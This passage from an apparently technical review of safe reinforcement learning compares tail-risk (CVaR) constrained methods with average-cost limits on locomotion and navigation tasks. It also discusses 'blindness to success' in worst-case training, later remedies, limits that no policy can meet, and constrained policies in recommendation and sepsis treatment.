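None of these methods made the worst episodes safe. As the penalties became stronger, return fell towards zero, but the worst 10% of episodes still had an average cost of more than about 130 on PointGoal1 and at least 200 on PointButton1. Each configuration was trained only once, and some had little chance of working well. For instance, one version set the multiplier from the worst 10% of the last ten episodes, which is just one episode.

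An agent can give up most of its reward and still be unsafe in its worst episodes. In a separate test with two hazards, the robot achieved nothing, with a return of −0.4, and stayed within the budget in 94 of 100 episodes. Yet the ten worst episodes had an average cost of 116, so the six unsafe ones must have averaged at least 177. A robot that stops inside a hazard would produce this pattern because it incurs a cost at every step. If this is what happened, the return was lost because training failed, not because limiting tail risk required it.

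The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, where simulated animals and other walking robots incur a cost of 1 for each time step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, their adaptation of ORAC. OQ-SAC explores optimistically and penalises the predicted tail cost, using a fixed multiplier chosen for each task. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian, which limits average cost.

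| Task | Return, OQ-SAC | Mean cost of worst 10%, OQ-SAC | Return, SAC-Lagrangian | Mean cost of worst 10%, SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on the first three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, its return was 12% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost on that task was 308, and its returns varied greatly between runs. On Ant and Walker2d, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run even though it limited only the average cost.

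The other two tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, didn't require a tail penalty either. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on mean cost, OQ-SAC remained tail-safe on both, and its return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246.

Tightening an ordinary average limit also made the Lagrangian methods tail-safe in some cases. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe when the training budget was lowered to 10, but its return of 1,693 was 41% below OQ-SAC's. PPO-Lagrangian was never tail-safe on that task. On Hopper, a training budget of 5 made both Lagrangian methods tail-safe, with returns of 1,000 and 1,319, both higher than OQ-SAC's. Each result comes from one training run, but they give some support to the reply that an operator can reduce tail risk by tightening the average limit.

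### What makes a tail controllable

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control its tail risk when it reliably produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. Over 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, and its typical returns were high on both. On the navigation task PointGoal2, safe episodes had returns near zero. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

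This explanation is partly true by definition. If the worst 10% of episodes average no more than the budget, then more than 90% of episodes must be within it. Frequent safe episodes don't guarantee a safe tail, though, as in the example of the robot with two hazards. The more informative part of the explanation is that safe episodes can have high returns on some tasks but apparently not on others.

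The experiments don't establish why. Every task with a controllable tail involved locomotion, and every task without one involved navigation, so the type of task and the pattern of costs varied together. To separate them, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
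| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

Apart from the failed run with two hazards, the tail got worse as hazards were added. But it was unsafe even with one hazard, which a robot can presumably go around without losing much reward. The multiplier stayed at 0.06, so a stronger penalty might have made the tail safe. McCarthy and colleagues' methods, described earlier, kept the worst half of episodes within a limit on a navigation task while losing little reward, which is further reason to doubt that safe navigation requires giving up much reward.

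Most of the main results are based on three training runs, and each tail estimate uses ten episodes per run. The robots don't serve users, so a bad episode reflects an unlucky layout or a poor policy. For agents that act on people, tail risk is probably easier to control when cost depends on the agent's own behaviour, such as its speed or the dose it gives, than when cost depends on conditions the agent doesn't choose, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

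In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) compared seven methods on five simulated tasks, with five runs of each. They added an artificial cost that is usually small but occasionally jumps. Their own method penalises actions for which several cost critics make different predictions. No rival had both a higher return and a lower tail cost than their method on any task, but they claim only one task on which it matched or beat every rival on both measures. On most tasks, a designer choosing among these methods would therefore have to give up some return to get a lower tail cost.

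Methods that limit the average involve a similar choice between higher reward and fewer violations. In OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a library of safe learning algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned the most reward during training but often exceeded the limit. P3O and PCPO, which are more cautious, earned less reward and had fewer violations. The charts omit data points beyond three standard deviations, which probably hides some of the most harmful episodes.

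### Over-caution and "blindness to success"

Training on the worst episodes can make an agent more cautious than necessary or stop it from learning. The standard way to maximise the mean return of the worst cases is to run a batch of episodes and update the policy using only the fraction α with the lowest returns. If a good strategy never appears among those episodes, the agent can't learn from it. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

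In one maze experiment, reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step subtracts 1, up to a total of 32. A short path to the goal passes a spot where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a payment that averages 32 points. The short path is better on average, but a longer path is better for the worst 5% of episodes. During training, the agent took the longer path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these was ever in the worst 5%, so the agent didn't learn to prefer that path.

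The agent usually learned nothing from the worst episodes either. Each one affects the update in proportion to R − q, where R is its return and q is the return at the edge of the tail. In most updates, none of these episodes reached the goal or the guard, so they all had a return of −32. R − q was then zero for all of them, so the policy did not change.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that this trap is very hard to escape. Suppose the worst share β of episodes all have the same return, and β is larger than α. The probability that the agent escapes within n updates, each based on N episodes, is at most

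n · e^(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 5%, β = 25% and N = 400, the probability of escaping within a million updates is about one in 80 million. Larger batches lower the bound further because they make a good episode less likely to fall into the tail by chance.

In two other experiments, the standard method for reducing tail risk made agents too cautious. The first was a driving game in which the agent had to follow an erratic driver closely without colliding. An agent trained with the standard method on the worst 1% of episodes stayed so far behind that its worst episodes had lower returns than the worst episodes of an agent trained on average return. In the second experiment, the agent rented servers to handle user requests, which occasionally surged. An agent trained on average return normally used four servers, while one trained with the standard tail method used eight at all times. An agent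 trained with a better tail method normally used five and added more during surges, so most of the extra servers under the standard method were due to poor training rather than the need to prepare for surges.

The better method starts by training on all episodes and gradually narrows the tail to α, so the agent sees successful strategies early. It also samples difficult conditions more often, such as a maze with a guard. Neither change was enough by itself in the maze. The agent learned the short path with gradual narrowing alone and remained stuck with extra sampling alone. Extra sampling also requires some control over the conditions, which an operator serving real people usually lacks.

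These agents maximised the return of their worst episodes, whereas a CVaR limit on cost restricts the worst costs and lets the agent learn about reward from every episode, so complete blindness is less likely. But the penalty for each unit of cost in the tail is λ/α, or 20λ when α is 5%. Before the agent has found a good strategy, avoiding that penalty may be easier than earning reward, which may be why WCSAC often took neither path in McCarthy and colleagues' maze.

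### Later remedies for tail training

More recent methods are designed to use all the data without controlling the environment. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a policy trained on average return with an adjustable one. This is most useful when the cautious action is also the best one for average return in most situations, so the agent needs to learn only the exceptions.

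*Return Capping* (2025) counts each episode's return only up to a cap, set at the edge of the tail under the best cautious policy. Successful episodes therefore still contribute to the update instead of being discarded. In the maze, the agent would learn that reaching the goal is better than wandering until time runs out, but returns above the cap would add nothing. However, the designer has to know or estimate the right cap in advance.

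In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) add a second training signal based on quantiles of the return, which the agent can learn from every episode. They ran several methods ten times each on a similar maze. The standard method still failed. Return capping, given the correct cap, earned high returns but didn't find the cautious path in every run, while their own method found it consistently.

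In a simulated moon landing where one side of the landing area gave unpredictable rewards, only return capping learned to land almost always on the other side. The standard method did better at balancing a pendulum. It learned more slowly than the other methods but, unlike return capping, reliably avoided the region with unpredictable rewards.

Luo and Delage designed these tasks so that the cautious choice would be obvious. They left out some standard walking robots, such as Ant and HalfCheetah, because a policy could earn a high return while the robot wandered near its starting point. They also don't know whether their quantile updates always converge to the best policy. Still, the comparison suggests that meeting a tail limit requires giving up less return than the early failures of tail training implied.

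### Limits that no policy can meet

The price inequality assumes that some policy meets the limit for every user. The earlier patient has an unavoidable expected cost of 3, so no policy meets a per-user limit of 2, and the price of that limit isn't defined. An average limit of 2 can still be met, because healthier patients' lower expected costs can offset the excess.

A primal-dual method doesn't report that a limit is impossible to meet. The measured cost stays above the budget whatever the agent does, so the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising until the agent ignores reward and just minimises cost. With a separate multiplier for each visible type, this affects only the patients whose limit is impossible. If types are hidden, enforcing the limit for the sickest patients would push everyone towards the mildest treatment. In the two-user example, the return would fall to 6 and the limit still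 wouldn't be met.

Realised-cost limits are especially easy to set so tightly that no policy can meet them. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason, requires the average cost so far to stay within a limit d at every step of a response. As in Sauté RL, breaking the limit brings an infinite penalty, so the guarantee fails if no policy can always stay within the limit. Suppose every possible first step has a cost of 1 and d is 0.5. Every policy then breaks the limit at the first step, even if all later steps have zero cost and the average over the whole response is far below 0.5. A designer who wants a limit at every step may therefore need to allow more cost at the start.

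### Measurements in recommendation and health

For systems that serve people, the performance lost to a limit depends heavily on what the designer counts as performance. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) studies a system that removes activities that seem likely to leave the user worse off, then ranks the rest by expected engagement. If no activities remain, it recommends nothing.

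The paper proves that, in its model, users' mean benefit is highest at an intermediate filter strength. A weak filter lets through engaging activities that people regret, while a strict one often leaves nothing to recommend. This result requires a filter that tracks welfare reasonably well, because one that removed the best activities first would harm users even at low strength. Up to the best strength, the filter benefits users on average but reduces engagement. The result is theoretical and was not measured in real users.

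*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) reports that safety conflicts with trying new items, which may improve users' experience in the long run. Its method starts with a strict safety requirement and relaxes it as it collects data from each deployment. But safety here means keeping overall performance above a minimum, so the system could meet the requirement while some users did badly.

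In healthcare, limits have sometimes appeared not to reduce performance. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) trained treatment policies with a constraint on lactate, a blood marker that rises as sepsis gets worse. The constrained policies had fewer unsafe courses of treatment and higher reward than unconstrained ones. The paper's explanation is that the constraint stops the agent from pursuing short-term reward while the patient becomes unstable.

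Lee and colleagues similarly found that their constrained agent earned more reward than the unconstrained one in a navigation task where a robot has to push an object.

A limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so in both cases the unconstrained agent must have failed to find the best policy. The constraint probably helped by steering training away from a poor strategy. Better unconstrained training could remove this advantage, so an operator can't rely on it.
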